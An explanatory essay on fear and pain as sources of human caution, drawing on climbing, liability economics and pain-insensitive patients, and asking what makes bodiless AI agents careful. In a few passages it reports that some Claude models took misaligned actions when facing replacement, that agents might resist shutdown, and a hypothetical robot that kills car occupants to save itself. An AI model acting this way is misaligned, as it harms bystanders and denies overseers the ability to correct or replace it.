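# Fear of injury and death as a source of caution, and AI agents that lack it

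## How fear of injury and death makes people careful, and what an AI agent lacks

Caution means giving up some speed or gain to make a harmful outcome less likely. People who do dangerous work have a strong personal reason to be cautious, because the person who makes a mistake is often the one it injures. A rock climber who misjudges a hold falls off the wall, and a pilot who misjudges a landing is in the aircraft when it hits the runway. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with little human direction at each step. Some agents steer cars or aircraft. Others are language-model agents, which are large language models that use tools, such as a command line or a browser, to complete a task. An agent's mistakes can harm other people as much as a human's can, but the agent has no body to injure and no life to lose in the sense that a climber has one. Does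 this make the agent reckless, or only indifferent to danger? Can anything else make an agent careful the way fear makes people careful?

Climbing walls are a good place to observe this, because an experimenter can raise a route without changing anything else about it. Pijpers and colleagues (2003), in *Anxiety-performance relationships in climbing*, had novices climb the same arrangement of holds low on a wall and high up. At the greater height, the novices reported more anxiety, their hearts beat faster and their muscles tired more. They also took longer and moved less smoothly. Orth, Kerr and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Relations between Spatiotemporal Movement Regulation and Performance of Discrete Actions*, review several experiments of this design. In one, eight men who had never climbed used footholds about 0.4 metres from the ground and then footholds at 5 metres. At the greater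 height, they more often touched a hold without putting their weight on it. Pijpers, Oudejans and colleagues (2006), in *The role of anxiety in perceiving and realizing affordances*, found that anxious climbers reach less far and also judge their reach to be shorter.

Slower movement, tested holds and shorter reaches look like caution, though some of it may be clumsiness. The 2003 experiments left open the possibility that frightened novices go back to moving as they did when they first learned. Orth and colleagues lean towards a change of intention, in which the climber concentrates on staying on the wall at the expense of making progress. The measurements fit either explanation, though tired muscles are not a precaution. The climbers in these height experiments hung on a top rope, which runs through an anchor above and catches a fall almost at once, so the real danger differed far less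 than the fear did. *Anxiety levels and physiological responses during top-rope and lead climbing*, by Czermak and colleagues, compared two safe ways of securing a climber. The average anxiety score was only slightly higher with the more frightening method, 49.4 against 46.9, yet 26% of the climbers failed to finish the route, while everyone finished with the other. Fear makes people careful, but it depends on how dangerous something looks as well as how dangerous it is, and it can impair the performance it protects.

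Economists who write about accidents usually focus on what people stand to lose rather than on their fear of losing it. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment by Gordon Tullock, who suggested that governments could cut road deaths by mounting a steel dagger on every steering column, pointed at the driver's heart. Cafe Hayek's *Promoting Safe Driving* (2007), a blog post by a colleague of his, describes the proposal. The dagger would change only the driver's own stake, not the brakes or the driver's skill. A stake is the part of the harm or loss from an accident that falls on whoever acts, such as injury, death or loss of future reward. As Michael Munger explains, Tullock also thought that airbags make a crash less dangerous for the driver, so drivers go faster and hit more pedestrians. Taking more risk because one is better protected from its consequences is called risk compensation.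 Pilots have a special kind of stake called shared fate, which means that an operator is hurt when the vehicle or the people in their charge are hurt. An AI agent at the controls has no shared fate, and a crash cannot injure or kill it even without an airbag.

### What a vulnerable body supplies

It helps to break "having a body that can be hurt" into parts, since a machine may have some of them and not others.

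Physiologists call the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli nociception, which is distinct from the unpleasant feeling of pain. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* points out that nociception can raise blood pressure or make a hand pull away without any sensation of pain. Machines have close counterparts, such as collision sensors, failed software tests and error logs. They differ from nociception mostly in coverage. Skin detects damage automatically and almost everywhere, whereas a computer detects only the faults that somebody set it up to detect. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file may receive a message that the command succeeded.

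Pain also makes people careful because it is unpleasant. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain in 2020, and it now covers an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience linked with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. The unpleasantness compels a response, which is why a hand on a hot stove is harder to ignore than a warning light. The closest equivalent in a machine is a penalty in training. A learning agent is trained to maximise a reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, so a negative score after damage pushes the agent away from whatever led there. *Suffering due to self-needs*, a book chapter that treats human suffering in computational terms, describes pain as a form of error signalling, and on that view the penalty serves much the same function. However, the penalty usually comes earlier, during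 training. Once the agent is at work, an error message is just more text or data, and it affects the agent's behaviour only as much as training has made it.

Fear makes people respond to a danger before it harms them. This carries over to machines fairly well. A designer can give an agent a negative reward for being destroyed and also, as *Suffering due to self-needs* proposes, for any state close to destruction, so that an agent that plans ahead keeps away from threats. The agent doesn't need to feel panic to do this. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher gives the example of his vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charging station before the battery dies, though he is fairly confident that it has no fear of dying.

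What carries over worst is death, a loss that cannot be undone. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, give the idea a usable form. They measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy it takes to undo it: anyone can put the lid back on a jar, but a jar in pieces on the floor is another matter. An agent is mortal, in their sense, if it can enter a state from which it can never act again and from which no outside reset brings it back. Ordinary training in simulation doesn't meet that condition. The simulated robot crashes, the episode ends, and the program puts robot and world back at the start. (A crash can still cost a learning agent the reward it would have collected later, which gives designers a partial stand-in for death.)

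Much the same is true outside the simulator. *Glamour muscles* (2023) points out that a machine with a flat battery will work fine when someone plugs it in tomorrow. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) stresses that software agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so it is often unclear what would count as the end of one. Even retirement need not be final. The AI company Anthropic has committed to keeping its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it retired Claude Opus 3 under that policy on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. But the harm an agent does to others can be permanent, because a pedestrian it kills cannot be restored from a backup.

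Christov-Moore and colleagues think AI agents' lack of mortality matters a great deal, and that mortality could give rise to concern for others. They argue that an agent that can be lost for good has to keep its options open, because every closed option brings it nearer to a state with none. Other agents in the same world can widen or narrow those options. If the agent's own future depends on theirs, keeping them in working order becomes useful to it, and if it also learns to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself, looking after them becomes part of looking after itself. The proposal is theoretical and untested, though they sketch a possible test. Its weak point is the assumption that the agent's future depends on the futures of others. A delivery robot's future depends very little on a stranger crossing the road, and making the robot mortal would not by itself change that.

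### Reckless, indifferent and risk-seeking

Suppose a delivery robot takes a blind corner at full speed and knocks someone down. At least three different dispositions could lie behind it.

A reckless agent recognizes a danger but goes ahead without giving it enough weight. The robot has estimated the chance that someone is behind the corner, but the estimate counts for too little in its decision. An indifferent agent gives an outcome no weight at all, so whether the robot hits someone makes no difference to the speed it chooses. A risk-seeking agent prefers a gamble to a sure outcome with the same expected value, which is the average result over many tries. Such a robot might give the injury its full weight and still take the corner fast, because it prefers a small chance of disaster and a large chance of a record time to a steady middling result.

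All three robots do the same thing at the corner, so you can't tell them apart from the accident report alone. The words "indifferent" and "reckless" also overlap. An agent that represents a danger to a pedestrian and gives it zero weight is indifferent to the outcome and reckless in what it does. But an agent can be indifferent to its own destruction and careful with everybody else, which people tend to overlook when they say that a machine with nothing to lose must be dangerous. Without fear, an agent has one less reason to slow down, but it doesn't gain a taste for danger, and any reason to speed up comes from its task.

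### A model of pace

A small calculation shows how much the missing reason can matter. An agent chooses a pace *x* between 0, standing still, and 1, flat out. Working at pace *x* brings a gain of 100*x*. The chance of an accident is 0.1*x*², so it climbs faster than the pace does and reaches 10% at full pace. If an accident happens, the agent loses its own stake *S*, and it also counts a weight *O* for the harm to others. It therefore picks the *x* that maximises

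100*x* − 0.1*x*²(*S* + *O*).

The benefit rises by a constant 100 per unit of pace, while the expected cost rises at a rate of 0.2*x*(*S* + *O*). The two rates are equal at *x* = 500/(*S* + *O*). If that value is above 1, the agent goes at full pace.

An agent in a position like a human's has a large stake of its own, *S* = 900, and a modest regard for others, *O* = 100. Its best pace is 0.5, and the accident chance is 2.5%. If its own stake drops to 0, the formula gives a pace of 5, but the limit is 1, so the agent works at 1 and the accident chance rises to 10%. Its regard for others hasn't changed, but their safety had depended on its concern for itself. If *S* stays at 0 and *O* rises to 1,000, the pace returns to 0.5 and the accident chance to 2.5%, even though the agent has no fear for itself.

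A substitute for fear works only if it adds enough weight to the sum. With *S* at 0, an agent that gives harm to others a weight of 400 drives exactly as fast as one that gives it none, because the best pace stays at the limit for any total up to 500. Above 500, the best pace falls as the total rises. Doubling the total halves the pace and cuts the chance of an accident to a quarter.

The model comes from the economics of liability. In the standard version, set out in Shavell (2005), *Liability for Accidents*, a person chooses how much to spend on care so as to minimise that spending plus the chance of an accident times the harm. One of his examples is how fast to drive. If the person has to pay for all the harm, they choose the right amount of care, but this can fail when they don't have enough money to pay. In Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with $30,000 treats a liability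 of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. He proves that under strict liability, where the injurer pays whether or not they were careless, people with few enough assets take no care at all, and that above some level of assets, care rises with what they have to lose. The pace model has the same shape, flat at first and then responsive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which looks at insurance for the most advanced AI, cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability. An AI agent with no body and no bank account is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, because it has almost nothing to lose.

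One might also use these numbers to tell the three robots apart. If the harm to others deserves a weight of 1,000, a reckless agent that counts a tenth of it and an indifferent one that counts none will both go at full pace. If the potential harm were ten times worse, the reckless agent would slow to 0.5, but the indifferent one wouldn't slow at all. The risk-seeking agent counts the original harm at its full weight of 1,000, so full pace gives it a net gain of 100 nine times in ten and a net loss of 900 the tenth time. The average is zero, compared with 25 at half pace, but an agent that likes gambles enough will still choose full pace. Offered a choice between 55 for certain and a coin toss for 100, only the risk-seeking agent would take the toss.

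An agent can also go wrong with none of the three dispositions. If it gives harm its full weight of 1,000 but believes accidents are ten times rarer than they are, it calculates the same expected harm as if the weight were 100, and it goes at full speed. Adding aversion, however much, is not a good fix. The agent needs better information about damage, which nociception provides in a body.

There are two broad ways to make an agent without fear give weight to harm. One is to give it something to lose. Arbel and colleagues want the law to recognise a kind of company run by AI agents and owned by people, which would hold the money and computing power that the agents need for their goals. A court could then fine the company, and a competent agent would avoid behaviour that would lose it more than it gained, whether or not it feels anything. The other way is to include other people's interests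 in the agent's decisions. Fisher uses a weighted sum of three harms: harm to the health of the people affected, harm to their well-being and property, and harm to the agent's own mind. He gives its body only a little value. His scheme is the pace model with more terms, and the hard part is still setting the weights, which he doesn't do.

Fear for oneself protects other people only as long as one can't avoid harm by increasing theirs, so giving the agent something to lose can also endanger them. The first calculation missed this because it assumed that the agent could protect itself only by slowing down. Suppose the agent with *S* = 900 and *O* = 100 finds a manoeuvre that spares it completely in an accident but triples the harm to others. It adopts the manoeuvre because it now counts an accident as a loss of 300 instead of 1,000, and a loss of 300 is small enough that it also goes at full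 speed. The expected harm to others, by its own measure, rises from 2.5 to 30.

*Suffering due to self-needs* gives a similar example, in which a big and very intelligent robot is sent out for a bottle of milk and a car is about to hit it. The robot can't deliver the milk if it is wrecked, so it destroys the car with the people inside, because nobody had told it to avoid casualties. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, raises a milder, legal form of the worry, that agents that value their own money could come into conflict with the people they work for, and agents that value their own freedom could resist being shut down. Tests already show signs of something like this. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* acknowledges that some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Fisher concludes that a machine built without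 a fear of death, but with a sensible habit of avoiding damage, would be safer for everyone, since fear is what drives people to extreme acts.

Two possible substitutes for fear remain. Instrumental self-preservation means avoiding one's own end because it would prevent one from reaching one's goals, not because one fears it. It affects *S* and has the drawback just described. Trained aversion is a disposition, learned in training, to avoid certain outcomes. These can include the agent's own destruction or harm to others, and a direct aversion to harming others would raise *O*.

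## People who cannot feel pain or fear

Some people feel no pain when they are injured, and a few feel almost no fear. Many of them have normal intelligence and can describe a danger as well as anyone. That makes them the closest human comparison to an agent that has information about danger but no unpleasant feelings about it.

### Congenital insensitivity to pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain anywhere in the body. The condition is very rare. One form belongs to a group of nerve disorders that affects an estimated few hundred people worldwide, according to *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain*. Faults in a gene called *SCN9A* cause this form. The gene carries the instructions for part of a sodium channel, a pore that lets charged sodium atoms into a nerve cell. The nerve cells that detect damage need this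 channel to send signals towards the brain.

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) traced the condition to the SCN9A gene in six children from three families in northern Pakistan. Each child had inherited a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. Cultured cells given the faulty versions carried no more current than cells without the ion channel that the gene encodes. The children could feel touch, pressure, tickling, warmth and cold. They also felt a doctor squeezing their Achilles tendon or drawing blood, but did not find it painful or unpleasant.

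All six children had bitten and injured their lips or tongue before they were about four, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. They often had cuts and bruises, and most had suffered broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped, without pain, or stopped using a limb. Their parents, teachers and doctors considered them normally intelligent, and the older ones had worked out which events ought to hurt. Some acted as if they were in pain after a football tackle.

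The research began with a different child, a ten-year-old street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house. The researchers never had his DNA, but his mother carried one of the mutations. Cox and colleagues present him as someone who had not learned to avoid serious risks. That may be right, but Kotsias, a medical researcher in Buenos Aires, points out that nobody knows whether the jump was another part of his act or he no longer wanted to live as he did. The stunts are better evidence than the death, because an audience rewarded him for them and he felt none of the pain that would have stopped another child.

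People who feel no pain can differ in how badly they get hurt, even within one family. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion* (Boughalem, Ciorna-Monferrato and colleagues, 2024) describes a Turkish family in which three living members are missing the same piece of the gene *SCN9A* and feel no pain. A seven-year-old boy bit himself and fractured his skull several times by knocking his head, and his mother's cousin has a similar history. The boy's aunt has damaged joints, but no record of broken bones or of injuring herself. Her temperament, her upbringing or luck may explain the difference. All three also lack a sense of smell, which the sodium channel encoded by *SCN9A* supports, so smell cannot warn them of smoke or spoiled food.

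Doctors know less about adults. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 22 cases caused by a different gene, including five adults aged 23 to 57. All five had normal intelligence, a history of injuring themselves and repeated infections. Three had damaged fingertips, and two had no useful sight in one eye. But these patients also produce too few tears, which by itself harms the eyes. The review also does not date the injuries, so the damage could be from childhood even in adults who later became careful.

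The standard advice is to replace pain with inspection and rules. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) reports the treatment of a 13-year-old who had lost a toe and part of a finger. It describes training the patient and educating the parents as the main protection. An adult can check their hands and feet every evening, measure the temperature of bathwater, and see a doctor after a hard fall even if nothing seems wrong. These habits work, but they leave gaps that pain doesn't, because inspection finds a wound only after it has happened and rules cover only the dangers somebody thought of.

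Sometimes other people have to carry out the checks. *When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes a woman in her early twenties with an *SCN9A* mutation who severely burned herself on a psychiatric ward. She also had a personality disorder and had hurt herself since early life, so her injuries provide little evidence about ordinary carelessness. But the staff relied on signs of pain and distress to judge how serious an injury was, and she showed hardly any. Rangith recommends examining such patients on a schedule, charting the marks on their bodies, and keeping hazards out of reach regardless of how they say they feel.

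### Not noticing an injury and not minding it

Someone who feels no pain lacks both the warning of damage and the urge to stop it, so it is hard to tell which loss causes the harm.

Cox and colleagues first diagnosed the families they studied with "indifference" to pain, then changed the diagnosis to "insensitivity". Some doctors use "insensitivity" for patients who do not feel pain and "indifference" for those who feel it but are not concerned about it. This use of "indifference" is close to what the word means for an AI agent. The six children were insensitive, since they had no idea what pain was like.

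Some of their injuries happen because they don't notice the damage, and others because they have little reason to avoid it. A child who walks on a broken leg for days has not noticed the break, and a loud enough alarm might have helped. The street performer could see the knife going into his arm but had little reason to mind. Nobody has measured how much of the total damage comes from each cause, and the balance probably changes with age. A toddler who feels no pain has no other way to know that its tongue is injured, whereas a teenager can see blood and knows what it means.

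Some other patients notice pain but do not mind it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that compares pain with learning in machines, collects several examples. People given morphine after a pain has started sometimes report that it is as strong as before but that they no longer mind it, and some patients reported the same after a lobotomy. In pain asymbolia, brain damage has this effect permanently, and the essay lists it among the conditions in which people maim or kill themselves. A German man showed the opposite pattern after a stroke damaged the part of his brain that registers touch. He could not feel a hot spot on his arm as heat or pain, but when the heat was strong enough, he became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he could not otherwise identify.

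These cases show that the brain handles noticing pain and minding it at least partly separately. They don't show how careful a person would be if they received pain's information about injury without the unpleasantness. Finding out would require giving that information back to people who had lost both, which a surgeon who treated leprosy tried to do.

### Paul Brand's artificial pain system

Paul Brand worked with leprosy patients in India and later at Carville, Louisiana. Leprosy destroys nerves, and many people believed that it also made flesh rot. Hektoen International (2017) credits Brand with helping to dispel that myth. He found that patients lost fingers and toes mostly because they kept injuring parts of the body they could no longer feel. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes a boy who turned a key in a stiff lock that Brand could not move. The key cut the boy's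 finger to the bone, and he didn't notice. Other patients lost parts of their fingers to rats at night, until the staff discovered the cause and supplied cats.

All of these injuries seem to happen because patients don't notice the harm, so Brand set out to build a substitute for the missing sense. His team put sensors into gloves and socks to measure pressure and heat while the patient worked. The sensors were hard to make because they had to be thin enough to wear, tough enough to survive manual work, and able to detect both a single hard grip and mild pressure repeated thousands of times, either of which can break down skin.

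The first warnings were sounds and lights. One early device played a tone whose pitch changed with the pressure on a finger. Patients who heard it got the information a healthy hand would have given them, at about the same time. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which summarises Brand's account, patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient, carrying on had an immediate benefit, and the injury would only matter later.

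The team then made the warning unpleasant by giving an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling. The shocks got the patients' attention, but when they wanted to do something that would set off a shock, they switched the system off, did it, and switched the system on again. Brand eventually abandoned the project. The equipment was expensive and kept breaking, but the more basic problem was that patients still controlled it.

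A stronger shock would not have helped, because a penalty that someone can escape deters them no more than the trouble of escaping it. Suppose finishing a job is worth 20 to a patient, avoiding the shock is worth 50, and the nuisance of reaching for the switch takes away 1. Without a switch, the patient stops, because finishing would bring a net loss of 30. With a switch, the patient turns off the current and finishes the job for a net gain of 19. If the shock were ten times worse, the gain would still be 19.

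People can override real pain too. They put up with needles and hard exercise, and a trapped climber may cut off a hand to survive. But they can't turn the pain off first. It lasts as long as the damage continues, so they need a good reason to carry on the whole time.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests why pain works this way. A person's plans are fast and clever but can rest on a mistake, such as a belief that the hot sand ends just over the next hill. Pain is a cruder check, but it depends on the state of the body and not on the plan. If people could dismiss pain whenever their plan called for it, the mistake that led them into danger would also lead them to dismiss the warning. The drawback is that pain can continue when it has no use, as it does for people with chronic pain. The essay treats this as a consequence of having a signal that people can't override.

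Brand's story comes from his own recollections, not a controlled trial, and his patients may have had sensible reasons to ignore unreliable equipment. Sensing has become easier since then. Mining Weekly's *Smart glove helps leprosy patients* describes a stretchable glove, partly developed at the University of Cape Town, that tracks pressure on the palm and fingers. A hospital in New Delhi tested it with leprosy patients. A better glove would help people who want to protect their hands but don't know when they are harming them, though someone in a hurry could still take it off.

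### A woman who does not feel afraid of snakes

Unlike pain, which usually starts with an injury, fear can start before one. The amygdala, a small cluster of nerve cells deep in each side of the brain, helps produce fear in response to threats. A rare genetic disease has destroyed the amygdala on both sides in a woman known as S.M. She scores in the normal range on tests of IQ, memory, language and perception.

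Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her when she was 44 (*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, 2011). They began at an exotic pet shop, because she had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. She went straight to the snakes, held one for more than three minutes and stroked its scales. On a scale from 0 to 10, she never rated her fear above 2. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although a shop assistant kept telling her they were not safe. The researchers had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When they asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious.

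At a haunted house, S.M. led a group of strangers down the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and startled one with a poke in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout. She found ten frightening film clips entertaining, though other clips made her feel disgust, anger, sadness and happiness in the usual way. She said most people would probably find the frightening clips scary, so she understood what fear was and when to expect it. For three months, she also carried a small computer on which she rated her mood at random times. In all 156 sets of ratings, she gave "afraid", "scared", "fearful" and "nervous" the lowest possible score.

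Outside the experiments, people have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues think she has great difficulty detecting threats and learning to avoid them, and that this has contributed to the number of attacks. But she also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, and the study, which covers only her, cannot separate the effect of her brain from that of her neighbourhood. *Patient SM*, a note on the website How Emotions Are Made, adds that brain regions with dense connections to the amygdala very likely also shape her behaviour.

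The pet shop is the most informative part because she knew that the snakes could bite and went ahead anyway, which was reckless and not merely ignorant. Her lack of fear explains why nothing held her back, but she approached the snakes because she was curious. Someone with no fear and no interest in snakes would have walked past them. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about pain: curiosity would combine badly with painlessness because injuring oneself produces unusual and unpredictable experiences.

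S.M. can be frightened in at least one way. The 2011 study predicted that danger signals from inside the body might still cause fear without an amygdala. In *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (2013), Feinstein and colleagues tested this by having S.M. and two other patients with the same kind of damage take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which is safe but creates a strong feeling of suffocation. All three had a panic attack, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. While waiting for the gas, however, the patients showed less bodily arousal than the volunteers.

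The result changes what S.M.'s case can support, because it shows that she can still feel fear. She has lost most of the connection between seeing a threat and feeling afraid of it. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, told Nature in 2013 that there is plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to responses to threats, but very little that it generates the conscious experience of fear. For caution, losing the connection may be almost as bad as losing the feeling, because panic that begins when someone is already suffocating comes too late to keep them away from a place where the air could run out.

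### Losing money without fear

Experiments with money let researchers put numbers on this. Most people turn down an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15, although on average it would earn them $2.50. Economists call this loss aversion, which means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. They describe its strength with a number λ (lambda). A person accepts an even gamble between a gain *G* and a loss *L* if

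*G* > λ*L*.

If λ is 1, losses and gains count equally, and the person takes the gamble above. If λ is 2, a common estimate for healthy adults, the $15 loss counts as $30, and the person refuses.

De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010), in *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*, offered many such gambles to S.M., to a second woman with amygdala damage on both sides from the same disease, and to healthy people of similar age and education. The healthy group showed the usual loss aversion, but the two patients showed essentially none and accepted gambles as long as the gain roughly matched the loss.

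The patients had lost the extra weight that most people put on losses, so their choices followed average payoffs more closely. They had not become careless in general. They still preferred gambles with a higher average payoff and responded normally to how widely the outcomes varied, without seeking out variation for its own sake. The finding depends heavily on the particular two patients studied, but it fits S.M.'s behaviour elsewhere.

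Not giving losses that extra weight can even be profitable. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave each player $20 and 20 rounds in which to invest a dollar or keep it. If a player invested, a coin toss decided whether they lost the dollar or received $2.50. An invested dollar therefore returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy for making money was to invest every time. A player who did so had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

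Fifteen of the players had damage in brain regions that process emotion, including the amygdala, the insula and the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. They invested in 83.7% of rounds. Nineteen healthy players invested in 57.6%, and seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain invested in 60.7%. The biggest difference came after a player had invested and lost. Healthy players invested again only 40.7% of the time, while the patients with damage in emotional regions did so 85.2% of the time. A loss did not change the odds of the next toss, so it was not a good reason to hold back.

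The patients with impaired emotions finished with $25.70 on average and the healthy players with $22.80. Each investment had an expected profit of 25 cents, so the patients' more frequent investing accounts for only about $1.30 of the $2.90 gap, and the rest was luck. The patients still had an advantage because the experimenters designed the game so that investing earned more on average than holding back.

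The game also limited players' losses, because they could risk only a dollar at a time. If they had to stake everything they owned on each toss at the same odds, their average wealth would still grow by 25% a round, reaching more than nine times the starting amount after ten rounds. But all of it would belong to the one player in 1,024 who had won every toss, and everyone else would have nothing. An exaggerated dislike of losing reduces winnings in the first game but prevents ruin in the second. Physical danger often resembles the second game, because no later success can make up for a fatal fall.

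### Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who worked on both S.M. and the investment study, based his theory of how feelings affect decisions on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. One of them, whom Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), had a brain tumour removed and remained highly intelligent. He could list the options in a social or practical problem and foresee their consequences, but his own decisions became disastrous. He lost his job, went into doubtful business ventures and ended up bankrupt.

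Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When something turns out badly, the brain stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. When the person later considers a similar option, the brain brings back part of that state, and the person has a bad feeling about the option before working through its consequences. This feeling is the somatic, or bodily, marker. It leads the person to reject the worst options early, which leaves fewer to think about. Damasio also allows for an "as-if" route, in which the brain produces the pattern of a bodily reaction without the body reacting.

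The main evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa gambling task, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. Each card from two of the decks pays $100, but every ten cards also carry $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. Each card from the other two pays $50, and every ten cards carry $250 in penalties, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually move to the decks with the smaller payments. Patients with ventromedial damage keep returning to the $100 decks.

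In 1997, the same group measured how much players sweated before each draw. Ten healthy players began to sweat more when about to choose from a bad deck, before they could explain what was wrong with it. Six patients never developed this reaction. Some of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. This finding bears most directly on caution because these patients, like S.M. with the snakes, had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it.

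The most serious criticism concerns the claim that the body reacts before the person knows. Maia and McClelland, in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), repeated the game with healthy players and asked them more detailed questions during play. When players were choosing well, they could nearly always report which decks were better. If they already knew, that knowledge can explain their choices without an unconscious bodily signal, and it might also have caused the sweating.

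Fellows and Farah (2005) found another explanation for the patients' failure. In the original game, the bad decks look best at first because they pay more and their heavy penalties come later, so players have to form a preference and then reverse it. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties appeared early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. This suggests that the patients had trouble reversing their first preference, not that they lacked a feeling about the future.

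These objections weaken the card game as evidence for bodily signals. They don't affect the evidence from Elliot's history or from the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, although an inability to abandon an old preference could also explain those patients' choices. The investment game makes it hard to say that emotion simply improves decisions. People with damage to the same circuits lost money in the card game but made money in the investment game, so how much a feeling helps depends on whether the risk it discourages is worth avoiding.

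### What these people still have to lose

Like these patients, an AI agent without a body can have accurate information about a danger without anything unpleasant holding it back. S.M. in the pet shop and Brand's patients at work are reasons not to assume that such information will be enough. Someone or something has to make it affect the decision at the moment of action, such as when a patient wants to finish a job or touch a snake.

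The patients can be harmed as badly as anyone else. A burn scars a child who can't feel it, and the street performer died from his fall. In the pace model, their own stake *S* is therefore as large as other people's, but they mistakenly behave as if it were smaller. An agent that gives no weight to its own injury isn't making this mistake, because its *S* is close to zero.

A woman who can't feel her feet inspects them every evening because she wants to keep them, and she can learn the rules from people who do feel pain. The habit makes up for the missing pain, but she already had the motive to protect herself. An agent can follow an inspection schedule more reliably than she can, but its motive has to come from its training or from the people who run it. The patients also have other human drives, which evolved alongside pain and fear and can go too far without them. An agent need not have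 the curiosity that led S.M. to reach for the snake, and without that or some other push towards danger, it would have no reason to do the same.

The patients also know that they can die. S.M. scores near the bottom every time on questionnaires about fear of various things, including death. Yet she was upset and angry after people threatened her life. She cares what happens to her, and she still says she tries to avoid snakes.

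## Drivers with better protection and pilots who fly from the ground

Drivers of safer cars and pilots who fly from the ground feel fear normally but have less to be afraid of, whereas people who can't feel pain or fear are still in danger. If people are careful because they are concerned for their own safety, they should take more risks as the danger to them falls.

### Seat belts and antilock brakes

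The economist Sam Peltzman claimed to have found this among American drivers. From the mid-1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that give way in a crash, which are the reverse of Tullock's dagger. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman modelled road deaths from 1947 to 1965 using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, then used the model to project deaths through 1972 as if the rules had not been introduced. Actual deaths were close to the projection. He concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the benefit by driving less carefully. The yearly figures also suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal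 accidents.

A projection like this depends heavily on its model. Graham and Garber reworked Peltzman's analysis in 1984 and found that regulation appeared to save lives if they changed the mathematical form of the equation. The injury researcher Leon Robertson objected that the figures mixed cars with vehicles the rules didn't cover, such as motorcycles. When he separated regulated from unregulated vehicles, he estimated that the rules had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. These criticisms undermine Peltzman's claim that drivers cancelled the entire benefit, but not the reasoning behind it.

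A taxi company in Munich provided a more direct test when it fitted part of its fleet with antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can brake hard and still steer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, who published a full account in 1994, compared these taxis with otherwise similar ones over three years. The company's taxis had 747 accidents, and the cars with antilock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Hidden instruments showed that the drivers of these cars braked very hard more often. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers, without knowing which brakes a car had, noted that drivers with antilock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and merged less carefully.

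In *Target Risk*, Gerald Wilde, a psychologist who argued that people aim for a constant level of risk, reports that the company then made drivers pay part of their repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. Accidents fell, so a financial stake may have restored some of the caution that better brakes had removed. But the company changed the rules for all its drivers at once, so there was no comparison group to rule out other causes.

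Studies of many more cars have found greater benefits from antilock brakes. Kahane and Dang, who analysed American crash records for the US road safety agency in 2009, estimated that the brakes prevent about 6% of all crashes involving passenger cars but make almost no difference to fatal ones. They found more fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road, which offset a fall in other fatal crashes. Faster driving could explain the increase, but so could steering too sharply in an emergency, since antilock brakes let drivers keep steering while they brake hard.

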